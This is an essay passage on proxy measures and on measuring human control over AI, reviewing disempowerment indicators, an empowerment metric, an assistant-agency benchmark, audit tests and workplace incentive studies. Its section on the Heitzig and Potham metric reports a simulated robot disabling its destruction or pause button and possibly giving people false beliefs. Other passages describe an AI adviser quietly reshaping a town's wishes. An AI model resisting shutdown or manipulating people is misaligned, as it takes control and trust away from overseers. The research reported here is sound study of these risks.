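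Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that Nguyen has identified it. Every proxy leaves out part of what people value, but people may still decide better with one when the full value is too complicated to measure. Ruthanna Emrys, who used to develop measures for the US government, argues in her review *Gaming, Metrics, and The Value of Ignoring Recipes* (2026) that Nguyen underrates how much power people gain from standardisation. Nguyen concedes some of this. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he thinks that measures everyone counts the same way, such as deaths, are very good for coordinating large efforts like vaccination.

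The evidence that capture is common is weaker than the evidence that measures change behaviour. Employers also look at law school rankings, so an applicant who follows them may simply want a job. To rule this out, researchers would have to find out which school she would choose if employers ignored the rankings.

If capture is common, though, it removes the usual means of correction, because people who have come to want only what the measure records have no reason to complain about what it omits. English patients under the 48-hour appointments target did complain, because they still wanted to book ahead, and one of them told the prime minister so on television.

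### The case for measuring these goods anyway

Economists who put prices on such goods point out that governments cannot avoid choosing. An official who rejects a crash barrier has decided that the lives it would save are worth less than its cost, whether or not she writes down a figure. Economists can estimate such a figure from choices people already make. Suppose workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year for another £500 in annual pay. Ten thousand of them would receive an extra £5 million a year, and on average one would die from the added risk. Economists call that £5 million the value of a statistical life. It applies to small risks spread over many people and does not imply that any particular worker would agree to die for that sum.

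Economists use surveys to value goods that nobody buys. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent a similar accident. The total came to about $2.8 billion. Most of the households would never see that coast, and without the survey an accountant would have put their loss at zero.

The answers are not always believable. Another team of economists asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds, and the averages were $80, $78 and $88. Defenders of the method blame the way the team asked the question. Sceptics think people were expressing concern for birds, and that this concern had no quantity attached. Emrys once attended a workshop on turning plants and rivers into dollar values and found it nauseating, though she thought the organisers loved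 nature and meant well. Their approach is easiest to defend when the alternative is to value a river at nothing.

Other researchers prefer to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. This method is attractive because each person decides how much each part of their life matters, so researchers don't have to put a price on friendship or decide whether a clarinettist should value the same things as a lawyer. The answers also predict what people do. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that those who gave low scores for their job, home or marriage were more likely to leave it later. Since 2021 the British Treasury has let officials value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year at about £13,000.

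The obvious problem with measuring welfare by life satisfaction is that people adapt to loss. German surveys that question the same people every year suggest that most of those who lose a husband or wife return close to their old level of satisfaction within several years, while people who lose their jobs recover less completely. A widow might again rate her life 7 out of 10, as she did before her husband died. Researchers who care only about how people feel can say that she has recovered, but someone who thinks the marriage was valuable in itself will say that the score no longer reflects a loss that continues.

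Life satisfaction scores are also a poor measure of goods that matter beyond one person's life. If a language died out but the grandchildren of its last speakers were content, their scores would not reflect the loss.

### Who should decide what a measure includes

Some philosophers of measurement think people can build good measures of well-being if those affected help make the choices involved. Evidence alone does not settle questions such as whether well-being is a balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings or also includes health and income, and how much each part should count. Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian worked with a British charity whose staff and beneficiaries helped define well-being and choose the survey questions. Sebastian Rodriguez Duque, Eran Tal and Skye Pamela Barbic started a similar project with a mental health service in Canada. Andrew Schroeder would rather use the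 values of the public as a whole, because he fears that people will lose trust in science if each group gets a measure to suit itself.

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that aligning measures with stakeholders' values rests on an assumption nobody has justified, namely that researchers could follow many different groups' values and still arrive at a sound quantity each time. He uses "quantity" to mean something with equal intervals, so that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Physicists sometimes needed centuries to find one workable scale for a quantity, and he sees no reason to expect that each charity or country could have its own.

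His main evidence is the history of measuring earthquakes. The Rossi–Forel scale sorted them into ten levels of intensity, using signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Citizens reported what they felt, and scientists used the reports to map the places most at risk. The scale was useful to the public, but its levels were not evenly spaced, and the signs did not always rise together. In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale based on the size of the waves recorded by a seismograph, adjusted for distance. Its modern successor uses the area of the fault that slipped, how far it moved and how rigid the rock was.

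Seismologists finally had a true quantity, but it described the earthquake's source, with one number for the whole event. People nearby wanted to know how badly the ground would shake under their own houses. To study that, seismologists in this century went back to collecting reports from the public.

Ohnesorge concludes that researchers will often have to choose between a sound quantity and a measure that reflects what people care about. He still wants measures to serve the public, and thinks philosophers need another account of what would make such measures legitimate. His argument draws on one case from geology, the measurement of earthquakes, which cannot show how often the conflict arises. Well-being may also differ from an earthquake in having no physical source.

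The history also suggests that a measure can be useful without being a quantity in his sense. The charity's survey could show which services made people feel worse, even if the steps on its scale were uneven. Equal steps matter more when someone adds the scores up. The British Treasury applies its £13,000 to every extra point, whether it takes a desperate person from 2 to 3 or a contented one from 8 to 9. Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance of leaving a job or a home changes fairly evenly along the scale, which gives some support to treating the points as equal, though with far less precision than seismologists achieved.

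Most goods have at least a partial measure that is better than none. The measures below mostly record a symptom of the good or people's own opinion of it, so they work better as warnings than as targets.

| Good | Main reason it is hard to measure | Best existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Its worth depends on shared history and on motives | Surveys asking whether people have someone to confide in, and how lonely they feel |
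| Dignity | What counts as respect varies by place and person, and people get used to its absence | Patients' and care home residents' reports of whether staff treated them with respect |
| Trust | It can change when someone starts checking up on people | Surveys asking whether most people can be trusted, and experiments in which people hand money to strangers |
| Meaning | Only the person concerned can judge it, and a simpler goal may have replaced the original one | Ratings of how worthwhile people find the things they do |
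| Skill | Experts recognise it but often cannot explain how | Several experts independently judging the same performance |
| Cultural variety | A single scale rewards everyone for becoming alike | Counts of the languages that children still learn at home |
| Natural beauty | It has no unit in common with the goods that compete with it | Visitors' ratings of places, and how far people travel to see them |
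| Curiosity | Its benefits may take decades to appear, and rewards can weaken it | What people choose to read or study when nobody is grading them |

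## Why human control is hard to measure

People can report in a survey how lonely they are, but surveys are a poor way to find out whether people control the institutions that govern them. Control is a capacity, so it depends on what would happen if people wanted something different, and records cover only what did happen.

Botswana had this problem for decades. One party won every election for 58 years after independence in 1966. The voting looked fair, but nobody could be sure that the party would leave office if it lost. In 2000 the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues classified Botswana as a dictatorship, because its rulers had never lost an election and so had never shown that they would accept defeat. In 2024 the party lost, and the president stepped down. Voters may have been able to remove their government all along, but nobody could have proved it from the earlier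 results.

### Power without its exercise

The political philosopher Peter Morriss used the term "exercise fallacy" for confusing power with the use of power. He and the sociologist Steven Lukes define power as a potential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, Lukes adds that people can have power they never use and power whose effects they do not intend.

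Lukes also distinguishes between winning an open conflict, deciding which questions come up, and shaping what other people want. The last is the hardest to detect, because a researcher has to work out what those people would have thought and done without the influence. If an AI adviser gradually persuaded a town to want what it recommended, the town would always get what it wanted, so comparing decisions with the town's wishes would not reveal the adviser's influence.

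Hayward and Lukes disagree about whether power is at work when people lose freedom in ways nobody chose, as when the separate decisions of thousands of buyers and lenders shut poor families out of a housing market. Lukes speaks of power only when particular people could have made a difference and so bear some responsibility. Hayward thinks this leaves out constraints that are just as unfair and open to change. Her view fits the gradual disempowerment hypothesis better, since people could lose control without anyone setting out to take it.

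Another shortcut is to count resources. Morriss called this the "vehicle fallacy", but Dowding (2008) replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that resources can measure power if researchers compare them with what others have. A shareholder with 40% of the votes probably controls a company if thousands of small investors hold the rest, but not if a single rival holds the other 60%. Similarly, the number of people on a supervisory board is a poor measure of human control unless we also know what the AI system can do without the board's consent.

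The philosopher Philip Pettit applies the same idea to freedom, which he defines as the absence of domination. An enslaved person whose owner never interferes is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, on this view, good treatment is no evidence of freedom. To be free, people must be protected in case those with power over them change their minds. If AI-run institutions treated a population generously, Pettit's followers would still ask what people could do if the generosity stopped.

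This standard can become impossible to meet. Keith Dowding argues that for any person there is always some group that could stop them doing what they want, so if that possibility alone counts as domination, everyone is dominated. Pettit's defenders reply that only groups ready to act together count. A class of students could force a professor out of the room, but no student expects the others to join in. Diners in an expensive restaurant, by contrast, can expect one another and the staff to help remove a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet.

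The reply also limits what counts as human control. Ten million voters could together demand that a government switch off an AI system, but they have little control if each expects to be the only one demanding it. Anyone who measures control therefore has to judge which hypothetical situations are realistic.

### Two committees

In an invented example, the towns of Northam and Southam each have a planning committee that votes on recommendations from an AI system. In one year, each committee accepts 98 of 100 recommendations. An auditor then adds ten deliberately flawed recommendations to each committee's next batch, such as one for a nursing home on a flood plain. Northam's committee catches nine of them and Southam's catches one.

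Nobody could have predicted this from the ordinary record. An acceptance rate of 98% might mean that the system is very good or that the members have stopped reading. If two of the original 100 recommendations in each town were bad, Northam may have rejected those two, while Southam rejected two good ones because a member disliked the applicants. A reader couldn't see the difference in the minutes without knowing which recommendations were bad.

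Ten planted cases are enough to separate these committees, because a committee that caught half of all flawed recommendations would catch nine or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. But Northam's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, so an auditor could not confidently rank it above a committee that caught seven.

Northam's good result does not prove that the town is in control, either. The committee's rejections also need to be final, and they might not be if the system could resubmit each scheme with small changes until the members gave in. The town might also change its mind about what it wants. Planted errors show whether the committee can defend its existing aims. To find out whether the committee could pursue new ones, the town would have to ask for something different, such as more parks and less parking, and check whether what was built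 matched the request.

### Indicators of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose several statistics for tracking whether people are losing influence to AI. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard to check these statistics against. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

One proposed measure is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. GDP values things at what people pay for them, so an AI adviser that every minister relied on might add very little to that share. If competition made AI cheaper, its share could fall while its influence grew. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator is enough, because investment, use by firms, robots, electricity demand and jobs all appear in different statistics. Combining more indicators would better show how much people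 use AI, but not whether they could refuse its recommendations.

The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes depends on what counts as making a decision. Northam and Southam would both report that people made all their major decisions. The fraction would also not measure control over the agenda. If an AI system cut a list of 500 possible factory sites to three, the board would still choose the site, but only from those three.

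Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. But even a simple law can hand control to an AI system, for example by requiring a benefits agency to pay whatever amount a model calculates. A complex law also isn't necessarily a sign that AI has reduced human control, since tax codes were hard to understand long before AI.

For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content people create. This would miss control over which works reach an audience. People could write every song on a streaming service while an algorithm decided which ones anybody heard. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that losing control of culture matters more than other losses because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted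 election results, which is much harder to establish. During the 2020 American election, researchers gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarised those users were.

The list also includes how effectively democratic procedures influence outcomes. This comes closest to control itself, but Kulveit and colleagues do not explain how to measure it.

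All these indicators also treat humanity as one group. If a few executives took over decisions that millions of voters used to make, the human share would stay the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a great deal), but acknowledges that this number does not show who has the influence or which decisions anyone can contest. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. Formal authority alone would not show that they still have such means. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708.

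The indicators can still be useful as warnings. If AI's share of decisions in a ministry rose from 5% to 60% in two years, that would be a good reason to test whether officials could overrule the AI.

### Formal measures of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to measure the capacity directly. They ask how many different goals a person could achieve, whether or not the person has any of them. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. They then square the probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2:

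power in bits = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Suppose a town council can have whichever of eight budgets it asks for. Its probability of getting each budget on request is 1, so the squared probabilities sum to 8 and the council has 3 bits of power. If it would get the budget it asked for only half the time, each squared probability is a quarter, the sum is 2, and its power falls to 1 bit. If it can get only its current budget, it has no power. A council that likes its current budget would have the same accounts whether it had 3 bits of power or none. The formula distinguishes these cases because it counts budgets that the council never requested.

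*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this kind of formula from explicit conditions. For example, adding a goal nobody can reach must leave power unchanged, and reliable choices must count for more than unreliable ones. The formula squares the probabilities to meet the second condition. The measure also allows for human error, so a very long list of options can reduce someone's power by making mistakes more likely.

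They aim to build AI that increases human power without having to guess what people want. In the 2025 experiment, they trained a simulated robot in a small grid of squares where a locked door stood between a person and part of the grid. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour in a world small enough for a program to list every square, but nobody has a comparable model of a country.

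A more basic problem than scale is that the measure gives every goal the same weight, so a shopper choosing among eight breakfast cereals has 3 bits of power, while a parliament choosing between war and peace has 1. Someone could weight the goals by importance, but that would bring back the judgements about what people value that Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid. The measure also would not fall if an AI system persuaded everyone to want the same thing, as long as they could still have got something else. This is partly an advantage, because people who have grown used to few options do not appear powerful merely because they are satisfied.

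Combining people's scores into a total is also difficult, because someone has to decide how much extra weight, if any, to give those with the least power. With the weighting Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, if two people each have two options, leaving one of them with a single option always makes the total worse, however much the other gains. But if three people each have two options, the total improves when one is left with a single option and the other two get five each. Giving even more weight to those with the least power would prevent this particular trade.

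The clearest conflict with ordinary ideas of control is over the off switch. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help, and that it might sometimes disable a pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call such behaviour undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increased total human power by their measure. But many people would consider the off switch their most important control over a machine.

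Heitzig and Potham expect their measure of power to miss some important aspects, and warn that a robot that maximised it fully might drive those aspects to very bad levels. They therefore have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. This is a precaution against the general problem with incomplete proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described.

### Testing how AI assistants treat their users

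*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with the AI model Claude, concentrates on individual users because individuals are easier to study than societies. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) instead test how AI assistants behave. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment, and test six kinds of behaviour that they think support it. For each kind, they used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users, sent the messages to 25 assistants, and had another model mark the replies.

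| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph containing one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision for them | 39.2% |
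| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being given the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the averages are out of date and the differences between models are more informative. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on keeping social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst at respecting unusual values. More capable models therefore do not reliably support agency better. A single overall score would have hidden these differences.

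People disagree about what the scores mean. An assistant loses marks for agreeing to be someone's companion, but a user who wants a companion could say that a refusal overrides her choice. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate some of the replies, and the raters often disagreed. The marking model's scores matched the average rating better than individual raters' scores did, so the model may be a good guide to average opinion, but average opinion does not settle what agency is.

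The benchmark also tests the assistant, not the user. An assistant could correct every false statement even as its user comes to believe whatever it says. Each test covers one message and one reply, so it cannot show whether someone who has relied on an assistant for three years can still manage without it. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as targets.

### Records that outlive their readers

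To correct an AI system, people usually need to find out why it acted as it did. Tallam (2026) argues in *The Khipu Problem* that an institution could keep every record and still lose the ability to do this. Inca officials kept accounts on khipus, bundles of knotted cords. Hundreds survive, but the people who knew how to read them are long dead. Scholars can read the numbers on many khipus but rarely know what the officials were counting.

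In Tallam's main example, an AI system refuses a request and a reviewer later asks whether the refusal was right. Several models, a search tool, access rules and a human approver may have contributed to it. The reviewer needs to know which documents the system was allowed to see, on whose authority it acted, and whether the software changed between the draft and the final decision. The logs might contain all of this, but perhaps only the engineers who built the system know which entries belong together.

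If nobody can tell which records concern the same decision, a reviewer has no case to examine. Tallam distinguishes this from two more familiar problems. If an approval form is missing, the reviewer knows what to look for. If the form exists but nobody can tell whether the approver influenced the result, people can argue about its meaning. Tallam proposes that systems issue a receipt for each important decision, linking the request, authority, evidence and outcome, and that they not complete an important action if they cannot produce one.

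The paper is conceptual and gives no data on how often records become unreadable. AI will probably be good at reading old logs, but people would then rely on one AI system to find out what another had done. An agency could test whether people can still read its records by giving a sample of old files to two groups of outsiders, asking each to reconstruct who decided what and why, and comparing their answers.

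### Drills, override tests and planted errors

The strongest argument against the claim that human control is hard to measure is that people can create the situations in which it matters. Airlines, for example, use simulators to test whether a pilot can cope with an engine failure. In 2015 news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a problem that the screeners' daily records had not revealed.

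Organisations that use AI could also plant errors, as the auditor did in Northam and Southam, or order a system to change course and time how long it takes. A hospital could run a ward for a day without its AI system to see whether the staff still know how. Such tests would reveal far more about control than AI's share of spending does, and many would be cheap.

Tests that plant flawed recommendations to see whether staff catch them have limits even within one organisation. An auditor can plant a flaw only where somebody knows the right answer, and staff may learn to spot the kinds of error that auditors invent. If AI systems became so good that only another AI could design a convincing error, people would also have to trust that AI. Staff also lose skills over time, so a good result soon goes out of date.

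The tests are much harder to apply to a whole society. Each ministry, tested alone, might manage a day without AI by borrowing experienced staff from the others, but they could not all do this at once. A country might manage without its AI systems for a week, but not for ten years while its rivals kept theirs. A realistic test might also mean stopping people's pensions to see whether officials could pay them by hand.

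Accidents sometimes provide the test instead. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals went back to paper. The failure showed how many services depended on one supplier and that engineers could repair the damage by hand. But everyone wanted the computers working again, so it did not test whether people could have chosen to run things differently.

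Elections come closer to measuring human control, because voters can use them to demand a change. But they mainly show whether voters can change who holds office. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future in which elections continue and representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. If voters replaced those representatives and the new ones approved the same recommendations, an observer would not know whether the new representatives agreed with them or had no practical way to reject them.

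## Field studies in nursing homes, clinics, schools and factories

Researchers have studied ordinary workplaces to test whether rewarding one part of a job harms the rest. They measured both after someone began paying for that one part or publishing scores for it. The results are mixed, and even studies of a single reform, the American report cards on nursing homes, appear to contradict one another.

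### Report cards for American nursing homes

In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and that November it extended them to the whole country. The scores covered ten clinical matters, such as how many residents had pressure sores, were in physical restraints or spent most of the day in bed. They did not cover the quality of the food or whether staff treated residents with dignity.

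The health economist Rachel Werner and colleagues examined records from 1999 to 2005 for 13,683 nursing homes. On average, care improved after the report card appeared, both on the published measures and on clinical measures that the agency did not publish. Homes that scored well on the published measures, or improved a lot on them, also improved most on the unpublished ones. In low-scoring homes, the unpublished measures stayed the same or got worse. Perhaps a well-run home responds to a bad score by training its nurses, which improves all care, while an understaffed home can only move staff from one task to another.

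In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012), the economist Susan Feng Lu found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and deteriorated on others. She found no evidence that they had cut staff or other resources, so they seem to have shifted effort from one kind of care to another.

In a related paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu used the reports of official inspectors. They visit each home about once a year, check it against roughly 190 standards and issue a citation for each one it fails. Six states got the report card seven months early, so she could compare homes there with homes elsewhere, before and after April 2002. Her sample contained 5,434 homes.

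In the six states, the share of residents who had lost control of their bowels or bladder, one of the published measures, fell by about one percentage point relative to other states (the average was 4.6%). But homes there also received about one extra citation per inspection for quality of life and administration (the average was 4.5), categories that include dignity, food, privacy and activities. Citations for clinical care outside the report card did not change.

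Lu suggests that two effects cancelled each other out in clinical care. Nurses had less time for tasks the report card did not measure, but some of those tasks overlapped with measured ones. A nurse who turns a resident in bed to prevent pressure sores may notice that he is dehydrated. An afternoon singing group has no such overlap with measured care, and it may lose the staff member who runs it.

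Nonprofit homes had fewer citations than for-profit ones overall, but they responded to the report card in much the same way. Among the nonprofits, citations rose more in homes that relied more on donations, perhaps because donors also read the scores. This finding is tentative because nearly half of the nonprofits gave no figures for donations.

The size of Lu's main estimate is also uncertain. Before adjustment, citations for quality of life and administration in for-profit homes rose from 4.64 to 4.88 per inspection in the six states and fell from 4.69 to 4.62 elsewhere, a difference of about 0.3. Her estimate of one full citation depends heavily on statistical adjustments for factors such as state, season and type of home. Inspectors may also have become stricter in states where the report card had drawn attention to nursing homes. The inspectors' "quality of life" category covers pest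 control and emergency power as well as dignity, so an extra citation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone felt less respected.

### Why the nursing-home studies disagree

Two other studies of the same reform also used comparison groups. *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* looked at patients who go to a nursing home after a hospital stay, and used small homes as the comparison group. *Does information matter* compared the same early and late states as Lu did.

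| Study | Comparison | Quality examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | Before and after the report card, 1999–2005 | Unpublished clinical measures | Better on average, but unchanged or worse in low-scoring homes |
| Lu | Early and late states, 2002 | Inspectors' citations outside the report card | Worse for daily life and administration, no change for clinical care |
| *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* | Small homes, 1999–2005 | Patients sent back to hospital | No improvement, though some published measures improved |
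| *Does information matter* | Early and late states, 1999–2005 | Quality of care in general | Generally no effect, but some improvement where homes faced more competition |

Much of the conflict between Werner and Lu disappears when we compare their findings on the same outcomes. Werner and colleagues studied clinical care, and Lu found no harm to clinical care either. The harm she found was in residents' daily lives, which the clinical records do not describe. Both findings could be right, because a home could have become better at nursing and also a duller place to live.

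The studies also cover different periods. Lu's figures cover only the first few months, when a manager who wanted better scores could move staff around but had little time to hire or train any. Werner and colleagues followed homes for about three years after the reform, but they were less able to separate the report card's effects from those of other changes in those years.

Differences in study design cannot fully explain the different results, because *Does information matter* used the same staggered start as Lu and mostly found no effect. It also found that the scores generally did not change which homes people chose, whereas Lu found that demand became sensitive to them. This difference matters because homes have little reason to work on raising their scores if families don't read them.

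Researchers who examined the accounts of 10,022 homes from 2001 to 2006 found a shift in spending that fits Lu's account. They divided each home's costs into clinical care and "hotel" services, such as rooms and meals. Homes spent an average of $1.78 on clinical care for every dollar on hotel services, and this ratio rose by 5% after the agency published the scores. This is roughly the same as moving $1 of every $100 spent on the two from hotel services to care. The rise was larger in homes with poor scores, empty beds or many competitors. The increase does not prove that meals got worse, because a home could have raised its ratio by spending more on nurses and the same on food.

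Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes improve in several important ways for an inspection and that nearly all of the improvement stops as soon as the inspection ends. The resulting ratings still help predict which homes are better, so they are more useful for comparing homes, as Lu did, than for judging how well residents live on an ordinary day.

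Lu warns against concluding that care became worse overall. If the published measures were the ones that mattered most to residents' health, moving effort towards them may have improved care. A resident might accept worse food in return for fewer pressure sores, but citation counts don't measure residents' preferences.

In 2008 the agency began publishing five-star ratings, which Lu (2023) told the US Senate rely heavily on inspectors' citations. The ratings gave homes a reason to care about everything on the inspectors' list, but not about anything missing from it.

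### Family doctors in England

In 2004 the British government began to pay family doctors partly by results. Its Quality and Outcomes Framework tied as much as a quarter of their income to 146 indicators, most of them about particular tests, treatments and ways of running a practice. The maximum payment was about £31,000 per doctor.

In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) asked whether doctors neglected unrewarded care once other care earned them money. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to compare 23 rewarded activities with 19 unrewarded ones. For each activity, they extended the trend from 2000 to 2003 and calculated how far the later figures departed from it.

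| Type of care | First year of payments | Third year of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tests and record-keeping | 14.5 percentage points above trend | 3.9 above |
| Rewarded prescribing | 4.3 above | 2.9 above |
| Unrewarded tests and record-keeping | No clear difference | 5.6 below |
| Unrewarded prescribing | No clear difference | 1.7 below |

Unrewarded care kept improving, but more slowly than before. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 46% in 2002–03 to 78% four years later, but the earlier trend would have taken it to 91%. The same pattern is possible in Wang and Huang's model of AI agents.

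How much patients lost depends on whether the earlier trend would have continued. The share of these patients with a blood sugar test had risen by about 20 points in two years, and such rapid growth often slows by itself. The scheme also began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no unaffected practices for comparison. When they tested their method by predicting the third year from the first two, the results were close, but predicting four years ahead is much harder than predicting one.

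The timing is still informative, because researchers who stopped after the first year would have reported large gains in rewarded care and no overall harm to unrewarded care.

Doctors also did better than the trend on a few unrewarded activities. For instance, they recorded the weight of more patients with osteoarthritis and gave antibiotics to fewer patients with coughs and ear infections. A practice in the habit of weighing patients with diabetes may well weigh others too.

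Habits may also persist after payments stop. Other researchers studied six indicators that officials dropped from the scheme in April 2011, and found that dropping them had no significant effect on performance for five of the six. A government might therefore protect more kinds of care by changing what it rewards every few years. But the evidence for this is limited, because the activities they measured all still counted indirectly towards other payments.

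### Teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, analysed a trial in 100 rural primary schools in Kenya. At 50 of them, chosen at random, teachers could earn rewards if their pupils did well in certain exams, with a penalty for each pupil who did not sit them.

Pupils at these schools scored higher on the exams that counted, but not on unrelated ones. Teachers held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams, but did not come to work more often or set more homework. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, schools with rewards were 4.2 percentage points more likely to offer preparation sessions in the first year and 7.4 points more likely in the second. The gains in exam scores were larger on multiple-choice questions and disappeared once the programme ended.

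Pupils seem to have become better at particular exams without learning much that lasted. But their results on other exams did not fall, so there is no sign that teachers neglected the rest of the curriculum. Schools may have avoided this by adding preparation time instead of taking it from lessons. The extra sessions must have replaced something else pupils did in the afternoons, but exams would not show what it was.

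### Factory workers in China

The nursing homes and doctors knew that somebody might look at the work they were not rewarded for. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied workers whose managers could not trace the quality of the work to the person who did it. The 126 workers, at five firms in south-eastern China, did simple jobs such as packing clocks and finishing alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but they checked no more than 5% of the goods and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every item and recorded whose work it was.

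Each worker spent about a day with the offer of a bonus for exceeding an hourly target and about a day with only a letter of encouragement. Half were offered the bonus first. In one session for which the researchers give figures, the bonus added about 40% to a worker's normal pay.

Workers produced 16% more with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate was 72% higher. Both effects were much larger among workers on a flat hourly wage, who produced 29% more and whose defect rate almost doubled. Workers already paid by the piece produced only about 4% more, with no statistically significant rise in their defect rate. The published 2018 version of the paper reports the same contrast.

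The difference may arise because piece workers were already close to their limit, so the bonus barely changed how they worked. They might also have already been sacrificing quality for speed. The firms had chosen how to pay people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The bonus was also brief, which gave workers little reason to worry about their reputation.

Hong and colleagues think many earlier studies found little or no trade-off between quantity and quality because they did not check quality in secret. Two of the researchers had previously run an experiment in one of the same factories, using tasks whose quality managers could see, and found that a bonus for quantity did no detectable harm to quality. They also describe a study in which an economics journal paid academic referees, the experts who assess papers, to meet a deadline. The referees replied faster and gave the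 editor equally good recommendations under their own names, but their anonymous comments to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

### Only goods that somebody measured

Researchers can study what happens to an "unmeasured" good only if somebody has measured it. In most of these studies, an official or employer had already decided that the unrewarded good was worth recording. Even the secret inspectors in China worked from a list of possible mistakes.

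Doran and colleagues began with 428 indicators of good care and could use 42. They dropped some because patients' records lacked the necessary data, and others because coding or medical advice had changed during the period. They wanted to include patient outcomes, such as blood pressure control, but could find none that were unrewarded. Their study therefore covers whether doctors carried out tests and wrote suitable prescriptions, but cannot show whether they became less likely to notice that a patient was frightened.

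The losses in these studies may therefore be smaller than the losses nobody recorded. The Chinese workers and the referees both took more care over work that others could trace to them, so it is reasonable to guess that goods that leave no trace decline more. Some of these goods may survive, though, because they take no extra time or effort, as when a nurse is kind while treating a pressure sore.

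Researchers can partly get around this problem by tracking hours and money, which are easier to measure than what they produce. If a home's staff work the same total hours but spend more of them on pressure sores, they must be spending less time on something else, even if nobody knows what. If the home has hired extra nurses to treat the sores, researchers have less reason to look for a hidden loss. They can also ask residents an open question, such as what has got worse this year, to learn about things residents value that nobody had thought to measure.

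### What carries over to AI

A nursing home that used AI to plan its nurses' shifts would still be under pressure to do well on the same report card, and its manager could tell the system to improve the scores. Lu's findings on nonprofits suggest that an organisation's good intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

The studies also suggest that unscored work often holds up or improves when it overlaps with scored work, as clinical care did in nursing homes. Unscored work that is separate from scored work is at greater risk, particularly if nobody can tell who was responsible for its quality. Someone looking for harm from an AI tutor trained to raise exam results could therefore start with whatever helps least in an exam, such as a pupil's willingness to ask odd questions.

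The effect sizes do not carry over to AI systems. The Chinese defect rates come from people hurrying at a workbench, and software does not get tired. With enough computing power, an AI system might do the scored and unscored work equally well. Other limits would remain, such as a nursing home's fixed food budget and the number of hours in a resident's day.

People also have motives for their work besides the reward. English doctors kept improving care that earned them no bonus, presumably because of their training and conscience. An AI system might behave similarly if its developers had trained it to care about more than the score, but studies of doctors cannot show whether such training would work.

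AI could also make this kind of research harder. Lu could compare early and late states because the report card did not reach every home at once. If most homes used the same AI model, an update could change care in all of them at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. In England, the shortfall in unrewarded care was not apparent after a year, and many developers would replace a model within that time.

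## Controlled experiments with AI models

Experimenters can raise an AI model's score as far as they like and check a second measure not used in training, which nobody could do in a nursing home. The method began with reward models trained to imitate human raters.

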